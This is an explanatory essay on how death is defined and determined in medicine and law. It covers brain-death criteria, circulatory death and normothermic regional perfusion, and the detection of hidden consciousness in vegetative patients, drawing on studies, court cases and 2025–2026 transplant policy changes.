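Doctors don't always follow instructions like these. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe a survey of physicians at academic medical centers that was done before the 2023 guideline. Only 25% reported examinations that fully matched the AAN's guidance at the time, and about 10% did not complete the apnea test. About 28% reported ordering another test to confirm death when a patient breathed during the apnea test, although a breath means the patient is not brain-dead.

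### The law and the hypothalamus

A patient can meet every condition in the guideline while part of their brain still works. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, controls several hormones, including vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Patients who lose vasopressin usually pass large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus, but neurologists have long noticed that some brain-dead patients don't develop it. Bernat explains that the hypothalamus often gets much of its blood from vessels outside the skull, so it can survive the pressure that destroys the rest of the brain. The guideline doesn't test the hypothalamus and expressly allows doctors to declare death when hormone control persists, although the UDDA requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain".

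This mismatch is clearly common, but nobody has a reliable rate. Bernat puts it at up to half of the patients who meet the AAN's criteria, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues report estimates from 9% to 90%. *Brain Death and Management of Potential Organ Donor* puts the rate of diabetes insipidus at about 80%, which suggests that roughly 20% of patients keep enough vasopressin to prevent it, though diabetes insipidus is only an indirect sign of hypothalamic function. A systematic review, *Hypothalamic-Pituitary Function in Brain Death*, found preserved function in "a substantial proportion" of patients, but the studies were too different to combine into one number.

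Whether these declarations are mistakes depends on which standard is the ground truth. If 100 patients meet the guideline and 50 of them still have hormone control, the top of Bernat's range, then the doctors have made no false positives under the guideline but 50 under the literal words of the statute. Fitzsimmons and colleagues use the statute and conclude that doctors are declaring living patients dead. The AAN considers the remaining function inconsequential.

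The 1981 commission tried to prevent this sort of problem by distinguishing brain functions, which a doctor can observe in an examination, from the activity of isolated cells, which may continue. This distinction covers scattered electrical activity but doesn't clearly cover hormone control, and Bernat accepts that patients who retain hormone control do not satisfy the statute. The clause about accepted medical standards is another possible defense, but the act does not specify who has to accept them. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) describes a 2015 case in which Nevada's supreme court asked for evidence on whether the accepted standard was the AAN's or Harvard's, which includes an EEG. In 2017, Nevada's legislature wrote the AAN's guidelines into the law.

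### The integration argument and Shewmon's cases

Better tests could in principle fix the problem with the hypothalamus, but they would not settle whether a person who has lost the whole brain is dead. The 1981 commission argued that an organism is more than a set of living parts, because its organs must work together, and that only the brain can direct them all. A kidney, for example, can stay alive on its way to a transplant after its owner has died. On this view, a ventilator supporting a body without a working brain is supporting a collection of organs, not a living human being. The commission also predicted that even with extraordinary care, vital functions would last "typically, no longer than several days".

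In 1998 the neurologist D. Alan Shewmon published cases that contradicted this prediction. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (Joffe, Khaira and de Caen, 2021) lists how long patients' bodies survived: one week in 161 cases, two weeks in 67, four weeks in 32, two months in 15 and more than six months in 7. The longest survival it reports is that of a boy who met the criteria at age four, after meningitis. His family cared for him mostly at home, with a ventilator and tube feeding, until his heart stopped at 24. The autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue. Brain-dead bodies have healed wounds, fought infections, maintained their temperature and gone through puberty, and some have sustained a pregnancy for months.

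A few well-documented cases like these are enough to refute the claim that the body can't stay integrated without a brain. We can't use them to estimate how many brain-dead patients could survive for long, because doctors usually withdraw support soon after declaring death.

Shewmon also compares a brain-dead patient with someone whose spinal cord has been cut high in the neck. If the vagus nerve is cut as well, the brain can no longer regulate most of the body. This patient needs a ventilator but may be fully awake, and everyone agrees that the patient is alive. Shewmon argues that the body below the neck is in the same condition in both cases, so if the paralyzed patient is an integrated organism, the brain-dead patient is one too. A defender of brain death can answer that only the paralyzed patient is conscious. But that answer relies on the higher-brain view, which would seem to count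 vegetative patients as dead too.

Bernat replies that technology can keep many parts of a body alive after the organism as a whole has ceased to exist. In this account, an organism is a whole because of a set of functions that its parts produce by interacting naturally, without outside control. Joffe and colleagues respond that the ventilator only blows air into the lungs and the body does everything else.

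The President's Council on Bioethics, a later advisory body, conceded in 2008 that the integration argument might be wrong and proposed a replacement. It suggested that a living organism must work to preserve itself. The organism must be open to its surroundings, able to act on them, and driven by a felt need, such as the urge to breathe. A vegetative patient who breathes unaided meets this definition, but a brain-dead patient does not. Joffe and colleagues object that the definition counts only work directed at the outside world, so a vegetative patient who also lost the ability to breathe would count as dead. They add that "felt need" sounds more like a soul than a biological concept.

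Other critics of current practice, Daniel Sulmasy and Christopher DeCock, think that the long survivors had severe brain injuries but were not brain-dead, and that doctors need stricter tests. That may be true of some, but it is hard to believe of the boy whose autopsy found no brain. Other writers give up the biological claim and defend brain death as a useful legal fiction that gives doctors and courts a clear line. Joffe and colleagues would prefer to abandon the rule that donors of vital organs must be dead and let patients in this condition donate with proper consent.

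Shewmon's evidence seriously weakens the 1981 argument. It has much less force against people who think a human life ends when consciousness is permanently lost, because their view doesn't depend on the body ceasing to function as a whole. For people who think any living human organism is a person, the evidence is a strong reason to keep protecting the brain-dead patient.

### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath had throat surgery in Oakland, California. She bled heavily and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it but later declared her brain-dead, and California issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allowed a hospital to treat her as alive. She went through puberty there and died in June 2018 after surgery and internal bleeding, so she has two legal dates of death, four and a half years apart.

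Shewmon reviewed videos in which McMath appeared to move when her mother asked her to, and stated in a California lawsuit that McMath no longer met the criteria. Other neurologists doubted the videos, and nobody repeated the full examination with an apnea test. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that the Oakland doctors followed the accepted standards but that the standards were inadequate.

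This dispute differs from the one about the boy with meningitis, where everyone could agree that the brain was gone. If McMath did regain awareness, almost everyone on both sides would agree that her doctors had made a factual error. Recorded errors of this kind are very rare. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that in 2023 the AAN acknowledged two false positives. The true number could be higher, because support usually ends soon after the declaration, before a patient who might have recovered has the chance.

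### Objections and exemptions

Jewish and Muslim scholars are divided over brain death, and the strictest authorities in Orthodox Judaism and Islam reject it. The National Catholic Bioethics Center takes a middle position. Its *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* describes death as the moment when the soul leaves the body. No instrument can detect this, but the center accepts the loss of the whole brain as physical evidence of it if the tests are rigorous. It objects to declaring death while the hypothalamus still works, because a person who is nearly dead is still alive. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* answers religious objections by pointing out that no one knows when the soul departs, but doctors and courts need a definite time of death.

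Another objection concerns disability. Many disabled people depend on ventilators, and if Shewmon is right, a brain-dead patient is a living person with an extremely severe disability. Declaring that patient dead would then remove protections that other disabled people have. A defender of brain death would reply that only living people can be disabled, and that someone who retains any consciousness or drive to breathe cannot be declared dead, however much they depend on machines. The two sides again disagree about whether the patient is alive.

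New Jersey has had a religious exemption since 1991. If declaring brain death would conflict with the patient's religious beliefs, doctors have to wait until circulation and breathing stop before declaring death. No other state has such an exemption. California and New York require hospitals to give objecting families some extra time, but the patient is still legally dead. Several families in Philadelphia have tried to move relatives to New Jersey, where a patient with the same test results may be legally alive. The American Academy of Neurology opposes indefinite organ support because it considers death a biological fact and believes continued treatment may give families false hope and deprive the dead of dignity. Supporters of exemptions reply that few families ask for them and that exemptions would prevent expensive lawsuits.

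Japan gives people more choice. Under its Organ Transplant Law of 1997, doctors could declare death by brain criteria only if the patient had agreed in writing to both organ donation and the brain-death determination, and the family did not object. Since 2010 the family has been able to consent if the patient left no refusal. Patients who are not going to donate generally remain legally alive until the heart stops. The ethicists Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross would let all patients choose their own criterion, which Bernat thinks could cause chaos in intensive care units. Where people have such a choice, even a program with perfect readings from a patient's brain would need to know where the patient was and what the patient or family had decided before it could determine whether the patient was legally dead.

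### The attempt to revise the act

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission began revising the UDDA. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the main questions, including how to handle hormone control, consent and objections, and which medical standards count as accepted. The commission also considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent", a change that matters most for organ donation after the heart stops.

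The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (discussion draft, June 2023) offered two wordings. Option 1 kept the 1980 criteria. Option 2 required permanent coma and the permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes, instead of the loss of all brain functions. Taken literally, the options would classify some patients differently.

| Patient | Option 1 | Option 2 |
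|---|---|---|
| Meets the 2023 guideline, no hormone control left | Dead | Dead |
| Meets the 2023 guideline, hypothalamus still controls hormones | Alive | Dead |
| Brainstem destroyed, upper brain still has some function | Alive | Dead |
| Vegetative state, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive |

Under either option, doctors would still have had to follow accepted medical standards, so the 2023 guideline would probably have protected the patient with the working upper brain. Optional clauses covered notice to the family before testing, time to gather at the bedside, and a right to refuse brain criteria. The NCBC warned that Option 2 would let doctors declare people in a persistent coma dead. That warning overstates what the draft allowed, because a comatose patient who could breathe or had any brainstem reflex would still have counted as alive. The NCBC's objection about the hypothalamus does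 apply to Option 2.

The neurologist Ariane Lewis reviewed comments that 41 organizations sent to the commission. NYU Langone Health reports that 34 of them (83%) wanted a revision, but they wanted different ones. Medical organizations generally wanted the law to match their tests. Some religious and patient advocacy groups opposed brain criteria altogether, and advocacy groups wanted doctors to get the family's consent before disconnecting a ventilator. The commission paused its work in late September 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a historical study from late 2025, attributes the failure to the evidence that bodies can survive for years after brain death, which left the commissioners unable to agree.

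The pause left the 1980 wording in place, and medical organizations have continued to build on the 2023 guideline. In April 2026, the Indiana State Medical Association (ISMA) announced in *New definition of brain death adopted* that it had made the guideline its policy. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, September 2026) reports the views of about 40 experts from 18 countries, most of whom had at least ten years' experience with organ donation or transplantation. At least three-quarters agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, whether the cause is a brain injury or a loss of blood flow to the brain. The experts did not reach consensus on which definition countries should adopt.

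## Death after the heart stops

Doctors declare most deaths without examining the brain. They use the other criterion in the 1980 act, the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing. The exact minute the heart stopped seldom matters. If a nurse finds at six in the morning that a patient died during the night, it is too late to restart the heart, whether it stopped at 3:10 or 3:20.

Organs deteriorate quickly without oxygen, so transplant surgeons want to begin soon after a donor's heart stops, when a resuscitation team might still be able to restart it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, counted 943 donors after circulatory death in 2010, or 12% of all deceased donors, and 7,283 in 2024, or 43% (OPTN, 2026).

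### Irreversible and permanent

The loss of a function is irreversible if no one could restore the function. The loss is permanent if the function will not return by itself and no one will restore it. An irreversible loss is always permanent, but a permanent loss might have been reversible.

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has a do-not-resuscitate order, and her heart stopped two minutes ago. Her doctors can't call the loss of circulation irreversible, because chest compressions and a defibrillator might restart her heart. To call it permanent, they must know that no one will try to restart her heart and that it won't restart by itself. The order settles the first condition, but a heart occasionally restarts by itself in the first few minutes, so they can't yet establish that she is dead under either word. At five minutes they can reasonably call the loss permanent, although a resuscitation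 team might still succeed.

Suppose a woman with a do-not-resuscitate order and a man without one lose their pulses at the same moment. Five minutes later, their bodies may be in exactly the same condition, but a team is trying to resuscitate the man. His loss of circulation is permanent only if the team fails, so the permanence standard classifies her as dead and him as not yet dead solely because of what other people will do.

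Bernat and other defenders of permanence point out that doctors have always declared death this way, without attempting resuscitation on every dying patient to prove that it would fail. They add that if no one intervenes, a permanent loss of circulation soon becomes irreversible. Critics answer that this shows only that the woman will soon be dead. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's point about the hypothalamus, that a person who is nearly dead is still alive, applies here too. Permanence also has the odd consequence that later events can make a declaration of death false. If a nurse who hasn't seen the order restarts the woman's heart at minute six, the loss was never permanent, and a declaration of death at minute five was false.

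"Irreversible" has a milder version of the same problem, because what people can restore depends on their equipment. A heart that an ambulance crew can't restart might recover in a hospital with a bypass machine. Surgeons also transplant hearts from these donors, and a heart that beats in someone else's chest had not stopped irreversibly. The usual reply is that the act refers to a person's circulation, not to the heart. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve cases where someone restarts the circulation inside the donor.

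### From the decision to the operation

A typical donor of this kind has a devastating brain injury but keeps some brain function, so doctors can't declare death by brain criteria. The family decides to stop life support because there is no hope of a meaningful recovery. Occasionally the patient is conscious and makes the decision, as someone with late-stage ALS who depends on a ventilator might. Transplant teams used to have to wait for this decision before mentioning donation. *Are you an organ donor?* (Stein, 2026) reports that new rules let teams raise it with the family earlier. The worry is that the prospect of donation could influence the decision to stop treatment. OPTN asked the public how it might detect such influence and got few suggestions.

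If the family agrees to donation, the regional organ procurement organization arranges it, while the hospital's own team stays responsible for the patient. After everyone involved holds a final check, the hospital staff withdraw the ventilator and other support. If the heart keeps beating for too long, the organs become unusable, and the patient dies later without donating. If the pulse stops in time, the staff begin a waiting period. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of procurement organizations, specifies that the treating team determines death independently of the donation process. Once the team has determined death, surgeons can start. In the conventional method, they flush the organs with cold preservation fluid and remove them as fast as they can.

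The waiting period is meant to rule out autoresuscitation, when a heart restarts by itself. The best evidence comes from a 2021 study by Dhanani and colleagues, which followed 631 intensive care patients after doctors withdrew life support. Bedside staff noticed the heart restarting in 5 of them. The researchers also reviewed heart and blood pressure recordings from 480 patients and found restarts in 67, or 14%. The longest gap before a restart was 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

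A five-minute wait would have covered all of these cases, the latest by only 40 seconds. None of the 480 patients had a later restart, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 160. At that rate, about 45 of the 7,283 donors each year would have a restart after five minutes. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and a few heartbeats would not mean that the person was waking up. Still, people chose the five-minute threshold from limited data, much as they did the carbon dioxide levels in the apnea test.

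Until 2026, national policy required a "predetermined" waiting period without giving a number. Commenters on a draft of the new rules asked for one, and OPTN set a minimum of five minutes between the moment circulation stops and the start of organ recovery.

The same package of rules lets families, hospital staff, transplant staff and outside contractors call an "unplanned pause" if they disagree about whether the patient still meets the hospital's criteria for withdrawing life support. The procurement organization must report the pause within 72 hours of its start or 24 hours of its resolution, whichever comes first. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, had ordered changes in May 2025 after reviewing allegations that a procurement organization had put patients at risk. It had also suggested automatic triggers for a pause, such as a change in brainstem reflexes or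 in the patient's score on a coma scale. OPTN's committee decided against them because an apparent change doesn't always mean that a patient is recovering, and it left the decision to the people present.

### Restarting the circulation in a donor

Surgeons who recover organs work under the dead donor rule. *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* (Smith, 2026) states the rule in two parts: surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have died, and no one may kill a patient to get organs. This is a rule against harm, and how it applies depends on the meaning of "dead".

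Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) challenges the rule. After doctors have declared death and completed the wait, the surgical team connects the donor to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through part of the body. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) describes two forms. In both, surgeons try to keep blood out of the brain. In abdominal NRP, they close the aorta, the body's main artery, near the diaphragm, so the pump supplies only the organs below it. In thoraco-abdominal NRP, the pump also supplies the chest, and the heart usually starts beating again. Surgeons therefore close the three large arteries that branch from the top of the aorta toward the head and arms.

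Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) appears to have a real medical benefit. The journal article *Organ procurement organizations should develop policy regarding surrogate consent* describes the observational evidence as strongly favoring NRP over conventional rapid recovery. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and that about 12 die each day because of the shortage.

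The argument that NRP breaks the dead donor rule goes as follows:

1. Surgeons may take vital organs only from someone who is dead.
2. Doctors declared this donor dead because circulation had stopped. They did not use brain criteria.
3. Loss of circulation counts as death only if it is irreversible or, on the weaker reading, permanent.
4. If someone restores the circulation, its loss was neither.
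5. NRP restores the circulation.
6. So the donor is not dead on the grounds doctors gave, and the surgeons may not take the organs.

The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross makes this argument to NPR and concludes, "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead." Premise 4 is especially hard to avoid because the team plans the NRP in advance, so other people in the building are already preparing to restore the circulation when doctors declare that no one will.

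Defenders of NRP can reject premise 3. They can argue that loss of circulation has only ever counted as death because it deprives the brain of blood, as Bernat's single criterion of death implies. If no blood reaches the donor's brain, and none ever will, its functions have permanently stopped. Pumping blood to the liver doesn't bring the donor back to life, just as a ventilator doesn't bring back a brain-dead patient. Most of the experts Procaccio and colleagues surveyed favored a definition of death that fits this reply.

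This reply is coherent, but American law doesn't clearly allow it. The first criterion in the 1980 act refers to circulation and doesn't mention the brain, and the second requires tests that no one has done on this donor. The reply also won't persuade anyone who accepts Shewmon's view that a body can be a living organism without a working brain.

The two sides also disagree about what closing the arteries does. After five minutes without blood, parts of the brain could probably still recover if the flow returned, which is why the surgeons have to close the arteries. Smith's title states the critics' conclusion, that the surgeons cause brain death. A defender would compare the donor with a conventional donor, whose brain also gets no blood after the heart stops, so closing the arteries leaves the NRP donor's brain no worse off. A critic would compare the donor with the same person if the arteries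 were left open, since once the pump is running, only closing them keeps blood from the brain. Both comparisons are accurate, and whether the surgeons seem to preserve a death or cause one depends largely on which comparison is used.

### The 2025 safety notice and the 2026 rules

The defense of NRP fails by its own reasoning if blood reaches the brain. In November 2025, OPTN told its members that it had verified reports of this happening. It called the events "extremely rare" and gave three possible causes: a clamp can fail, a donor's arteries can follow an unusual course, and blood can flow around the blockage through smaller vessels. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life" in them.

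The notice advised surgeons to close the arteries and cut them on the side nearer the head, leaving the cut ends open. If a clamp leaks, the blood drains out of the body instead of building up enough pressure to reach the brain. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a May 2026 message, added that teams must not give donors paralyzing drugs, because these could hide an attempt to breathe. If signs of life appear, the team must immediately return the donor to the care of the doctors who had been treating them.

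Signs of life can be hard to recognize. According to OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), a record of a June meeting, members disagreed about whether diaphragm movement would show that blood had reached the brain or could be a spinal reflex. They found that the medical literature didn't settle the question, and agreed that procurement teams should stop and let the patient's clinical team decide. Some members also doubted that people who register as donors when they get a driver's license have agreed to a procedure that might restore blood flow to their brains.

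On November 6, 2026, OPTN's board approved the first phase of the first national policy on NRP, to take effect on December 6. According to NPR, the policy requires surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them, and recommends against paralyzing drugs. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, called the cutting a second safeguard and said that NRP is safe if surgeons do it properly. Morgan replied that the policy adds little, and critics say most surgeons already do both. She also objected that the board had acted on an emergency basis before the public could comment. In May, OPTN had written that any NRP policy would go through public comment before reaching the board.

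Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, told NPR that the fundamental issues were still unresolved. Some commenters on OPTN's donation rules asked how death stays permanent when a team uses NRP, and OPTN replied that this was outside the scope of that proposal. OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* has a heading on the definition of death, but the text beneath it covers only how to keep blood from the brain and what to do if that fails. These safeguards reduce uncertainty about whether blood is reaching the brain, but not about the definition of death, because a donor whose brain certainly gets no blood still has a restored circulation.

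### One body, several plans

Four patients might all have identical readings five minutes after the last pulse. Under the permanence standard, their status depends on what happens next.

| Situation | Circulation permanently lost? | Brain function permanently lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate order, no NRP | Yes | Yes |
| Team attempting resuscitation | Only if the attempt fails | Only if the attempt fails |
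| NRP planned, flow to the brain blocked | No | Yes |
| NRP planned, but the block will leak | No | Uncertain |

A program that reads only the heart monitor would have to give all four patients the same label. It would also need the resuscitation order and the surgical plan, which record other people's intentions, to tell the first three apart. Identifying the fourth would require predicting that a clamp would fail.

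Some people see this as a reason to reject permanence. If death is a biological event, then patients in the same bodily condition are either all dead or all alive, and no form or surgical plan can change that. The safest course would be to wait until no one could restart the circulation, but there is no agreed figure for how long that takes, and many organs would be lost in the meantime. People who accept permanence can reply that the woman with cancer refused resuscitation, so her doctors have no reason to treat her as alive just because it might have worked. Her refusal is a good reason not to resuscitate her, but it is less clearly a reason to call her dead.

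The NRP rules also require hospitals to be able to reverse a declaration of death. If a donor shows signs of life, someone the hospital has recorded as dead becomes a patient again within seconds. If a records program treated "dead" as final and cancelled drug orders and alarms when a doctor entered it, this donor would be wrongly recorded as dead and have neither in place when they needed care again.

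## The vegetative state and hidden consciousness

The law treats a patient in a vegetative state as alive, but relatives may feel that the patient is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead, according to *Interpreting chronic disorders of consciousness*. Few people other than supporters of the higher-brain criterion argue that these patients have died. Families, doctors and courts dispute when treatment may stop. The answer can depend on whether the patient is aware, which doctors have often misjudged.

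### Wakefulness and awareness

Doctors judge wakefulness mainly by whether the eyes open, and awareness by whether the patient does anything on purpose.

| Condition | Eyes | Awareness | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | Closed | None | Dead in most countries |
| Coma | Closed | No sign | Alive |
| Vegetative state | Open at times | No sign | Alive |
| Minimally conscious state | Open at times | Small, inconsistent signs | Alive |
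| Locked-in syndrome | Open at times | Full, but the body is almost completely paralyzed | Alive |

A comatose patient may look much like a brain-dead one, but still has some brain function. McDonough (2026) explains in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* that most patients open their eyes within about two weeks of the injury. If they still do nothing on purpose, doctors call the condition a vegetative state. A minimally conscious patient might follow a moving object with their eyes or squeeze a hand when asked, but not every time. Neurologists add "plus" to the diagnosis if the patient can follow commands or speak intelligibly, and "minus" if not. Locked-in syndrome, which can follow a stroke or a disease such as ALS, leaves the mind intact. A doctor who looked only for movement in the arms and legs could mistake a locked-in patient for a vegetative one.

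### The bedside scale

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which Joseph Giacino and colleagues published in 2004, is an operational definition of these states. An examiner scores the patient's hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal, for a total between 0 and 23. A response to a spoken command counts only if the patient makes the right movement in at least three of four trials.

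The diagnosis depends on the separate scores, not the total. A patient is vegetative only if every score is at or below its limit, and a single score above its limit is usually enough for a diagnosis of minimal consciousness. A patient with a total of 9 can therefore be vegetative, while one with a total of 5 whose eyes follow a moving object is minimally conscious. Patients leave the minimally conscious state when they can accurately answer simple yes-or-no questions or use an object properly, for instance by bringing a cup to their mouth.

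*Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009) compared the scale with the informal judgement of medical teams in Belgium. The teams had unanimously diagnosed 44 patients as vegetative, but the scale showed signs of awareness in 18 of them, or 41%. Two studies from the 1990s had found error rates of 37% and 43%. The teams could not agree on a diagnosis for another 18 patients, 16 of whom showed signs of awareness on the scale.

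The researchers calculated these rates by treating the scale as the ground truth. They also knew each team's diagnosis before examining the patient, which may have influenced them. The teams most often missed purposeful eye movements. Three of the 18 misdiagnosed patients showed no sign of awareness except fixing their gaze on something. If the scale's designers had not counted this as awareness, the error rate would have been 15 out of 44, or 34%.

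Awareness can also come and go, so a single examination may miss it. European and American guidelines strongly recommend at least five examinations, according to *An innovative approach for the evaluation of prolonged disorders of consciousness*.

Doctors used to call a vegetative state "permanent" once it had lasted three months, or twelve months if the cause was a blow to the head. In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology and two partner organizations recommended replacing this word with "chronic" and stating how long the condition had lasted, because some patients had regained awareness after these cut-offs. Unlike "chronic", which only describes what has already happened, "permanent" is a prediction, and it can seem to come true if a family stops treatment because of it.

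### Four court cases

A car crash in Missouri in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a vegetative state, and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri's supreme court refused to allow this because there was no "clear and convincing" evidence that she would have wanted it. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four. The majority accepted that a competent adult has a constitutional interest in refusing treatment, but held that the Constitution allows a state to demand clear and convincing evidence of what an incompetent patient would have chosen, though it does not require states to do so.

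The U.S. Supreme Court called the standard of proof a judgment about "how the risk of error should be distributed", so it works much like a classifier's threshold. A demanding standard prevents some deaths that patients would not have wanted, but it also keeps some patients alive who would have refused treatment. The majority argued that continuing treatment by mistake can be corrected later, unlike withdrawing it by mistake. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that either mistake is irrevocable for the patient. New witnesses later described Cruzan's wishes, and a Missouri judge allowed the hospital to stop feeding her. She died in December 1990.

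Tony Bland, a teenage football fan, suffered severe brain damage in the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium in England. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that his doctors could stop feeding him. The judges agreed that he was alive, because his brainstem still worked. They held that tube feeding was part of his medical treatment, that it no longer served his best interests, and that his doctors therefore had no duty to continue it. Stopping it counted as an omission, whereas a lethal injection would still have been murder. Some of the judges doubted that this distinction made moral sense. Others deny that tube feeding is medical treatment at all. Pope John Paul II, for example, said in 2004 that providing food and water, even by tube, is not a medical act and is in principle obligatory.

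Terri Schiavo's heart stopped in Florida in 1990, which damaged her brain. Her husband said she would not have wanted to live in that condition. Her parents disagreed and believed she responded to them. In 2000 a state judge found clear and convincing evidence that she was in a vegetative state and that she would have refused treatment. He based the second finding on remarks she had made to her husband and his relatives. Florida's legislature passed a law that let the governor have her feeding tube put back, but the state's supreme court struck down the law because it breached the separation of powers. In March 2005 Congress gave her parents the right to sue in federal court. The federal judges refused to order the tube put back because they found that her parents were unlikely to win, and she died that month.

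In the last case, *An NHS Trust and others (Respondents) v Y* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered whether doctors needed a court's approval to stop feeding a man known as Y, who had severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. His doctors and family agreed that feeding him was not in his best interests. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the judges found no requirement for court approval in the common law or the European Convention on Human Rights. They reasoned that doctors need a justification for treating someone who can't consent, and that this justification is gone once the treatment no longer serves the patient's interests. If the people involved disagree or the decision is finely balanced, they should still go to court.

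None of these courts had to decide what makes someone a person. The American courts based their decisions mainly on what the patient would have chosen, and the English courts on the patient's best interests. But in all four cases, the diagnosis relied largely on behavior. The summary of *Cruzan* describes a vegetative patient as someone who "evinces no indications of significant cognitive function", which would also be true of a patient who was aware but couldn't show it.

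### Looking for commands in the brain

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a woman who had been in a vegetative state for about six months after a traffic accident. They placed her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. McDonough reports that the tennis task activated a region involved in movement and the house task activated regions involved in navigation, just as in healthy volunteers. Other volunteers who heard the same key words without being told to imagine anything did not show these patterns. Researchers call such hidden awareness covert consciousness or, when the evidence is a response to commands, cognitive motor dissociation.

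Scanners are expensive, and moving a patient to one can be risky. An EEG uses electrodes on the scalp and works at the bedside. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, used it with a man whose diagnosis had been vegetative for 12 years:

1. Through earphones, the man heard 180 instructions in mixed order to try to move his right hand, try to move his left hand, or relax.
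2. The researchers discarded trials in which muscle activity had spoiled the recording, which left 103.
3. For each moment of a trial, a program measured the strength of the brain's rhythms in four frequency bands on each side of the head, which gave eight numbers.
4. The program learned from nine-tenths of the trials which numbers went with "move" and which with "relax". It then guessed the instruction for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had guessed every trial once.
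5. The researchers shuffled the instructions 1,000 times and reran the program to see how well it could do by luck.

The program distinguished left-hand trials from rest with up to 67% accuracy, which was too high to plausibly be luck. It found no reliable difference for the right hand. The researchers concluded that the man was trying to follow the commands and was therefore aware.

The training labels in this procedure are the instructions given to the patient, so the classifier never learns "aware" as a category. People infer awareness from the classifier's ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial.

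Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University used a similar method in 2019 with 104 unresponsive patients in intensive care, telling them to open and close a hand or to stop. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury*, 15% had brain activity that differed reliably between the commands. A year later, 44% of those patients could function independently for up to eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others. The first positive recordings came a median of four days after injury, which may be too late for many patients. McDonough cites research suggesting that 70% of deaths from traumatic brain injury in intensive care follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days.

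*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centers tested 353 adults with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one brain test. These 60 included 28 (20%) of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state. The rate at individual centers ranged from 2% to 45%, partly because the centers used different tasks and recruited different patients.

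The two kinds of test agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Only 13% of the patients tested with EEG alone and 18% of those tested with MRI alone were positive, compared with 46% of those who had both. A second test may detect aware patients whom the first missed, but it also adds another chance of a false positive in unaware patients.

### What a negative result means

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside. Only 43 (38%) passed a brain test. Between 70% and 100% of healthy volunteers at the same centers passed, depending on the method. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, which is harder than squeezing a hand once.

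Suppose a hospital tests 100 unresponsive patients, 40 of whom are aware, and the test wrongly identifies 5% of the unaware patients as aware. Three of the 60 unaware patients will test positive and 57 will test negative. The chance that a patient who tests negative is aware depends on how many of the 40 aware patients the test detects.

| Aware patients who pass | Aware patients missed | All negative results | Chance that a negative patient is aware |
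|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 57 | 0% |
| 70% | 12 | 69 | 17% |
| 38% | 25 | 82 | 30% |

If 38% of aware patients pass, a negative result only lowers the chance that a patient is aware from 40% to 30%, which is a poor reason to change anyone's care. Cruse and colleagues call such a result "null" instead of negative. David Fischer, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told McDonough that when families ask whether a patient knows they are there, he says he doesn't know. A program that stored the result as "not aware" would record a conclusion that the test doesn't support.

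### False positives

A positive result is better evidence, as long as the test rarely flags patients who are not responding. To check this, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG methods. They tested the methods on recordings from 974 patients who had received no study commands, so every positive result was false. Seven methods flagged between 0% and 7% of the patients. The other three flagged 14%, 22% and 23%, and did about as badly on 730 new patients. In people comatose after a cardiac arrest, the same three flagged between 12% and 27%.

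The method that flagged 14% has too low a threshold. It makes ten guesses about which of eight options the patient is attending to, and counts the patient as positive if more than 23% are right, meaning at least three. For a patient who understood nothing, it would get at least three right by luck about 12% of the time. Repeating the test makes a false positive more likely. In a group of 639 patients, this method flagged 14% with one run and 63% at least once with seven runs.

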